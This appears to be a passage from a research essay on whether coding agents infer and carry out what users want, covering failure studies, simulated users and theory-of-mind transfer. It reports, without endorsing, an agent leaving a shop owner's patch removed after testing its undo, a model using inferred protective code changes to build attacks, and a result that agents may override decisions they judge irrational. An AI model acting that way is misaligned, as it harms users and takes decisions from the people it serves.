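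Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the failures by cause. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%, and in another 12% the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement. So on these tasks, agents more often failed to carry out what the user wanted than to understand it.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCodeBench*, found something similar with newer models. Their simulated users add demands that suit their circumstances. A shop owner, for instance, can't install software and wants to be able to undo the change. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied both the original task and the added demands in 48 of 100 cases. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Luna every demand in the first message, its success rate rose only from 19% to 20%, so late disclosure was probably not the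 main obstacle. GPT-6 Luna's scores are low partly because the researchers had looked for tasks that it could solve only without the added demands.

An agent can understand what someone wants and still fail to deliver it. In one case, an agent wrote a patch for a shop owner, along with a procedure to undo it. The agent then tested the procedure, which successfully removed the patch, and did not reapply it.

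Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, examined 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools. Only a third had three or more user messages, and in those sessions people often switched between asking questions, planning and requesting changes. The patterns differed markedly from those in three public collections. A low score with one kind of simulated user therefore doesn't show how often agents disappoint people in general.

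### Whether the skill transfers

No published study seems to measure whether skill at reading code history carries over to understanding people. *Learning to Commit* infers maintainers' preferences from past commits, but only within one project, and leaves transfer even to broader coding tasks for future work. ToM-SWE infers preferences from conversations, and its researchers leave open whether the approach would work outside software.

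Indirect evidence is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions trained to reason step by step, a kind of training that has greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming. The reasoning models tested, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning did not give small models a general theory-of-mind ability. These studies concern older or smaller models, and none involves version history.

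People in many settings try things, undo them and leave them unfinished, so a model that has learned to infer why a developer reverted a commit might also be somewhat better at inferring why someone cancelled an appointment. But commits are unusually easy to interpret. They usually have a narrow purpose, often come with an explanation, and change something that a computer can test. A person deciding whether to move house may have several conflicting goals and no clear idea of how to rank them.

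Researchers could train one copy of a model to explain commits and another on the same code without its history, then test both on records unrelated to programming. Wikipedia would be a good source, since its editors also revert changes and often give reasons. If the copy trained to explain commits improved only on code, it would probably have learned the habits of programmers. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) recommends training coding agents on both useful and misleading history so that they learn when to rely on it, and the same mixture would be useful here.

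### Knowing a goal and sharing it

Better inference wouldn't by itself make a model want what people want. In the vase experiments, these are separate steps. The algorithm first estimates Alice's weights, θ_Alice. The researchers then combine them with the weights from her instructions, θ_spec, to give the robot its own goal:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec,

where λ sets how much the instructions count. The robot spares the vase only because the researchers included θ_Alice in its goal. If they had subtracted it, an equally accurate estimate would have given the robot a reason to break vases. Similarly, GLM 5.3 could identify the Firefox changes that were meant to protect users and then use them to build attacks. Zhou and colleagues warn that user models like theirs could serve manipulation or surveillance.

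Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent designed to pursue a person's inferred goals can score better by overriding the person's decisions if it regards the person as irrational. If it has mistaken a deliberate choice for an error, it will override a decision that was right. Shah and colleagues suggest that when a robot's inferences conflict with its instructions, it could tell the person and ask for more information. A coding agent could likewise ask the booking program's developer about "tomorrow" before changing the code.
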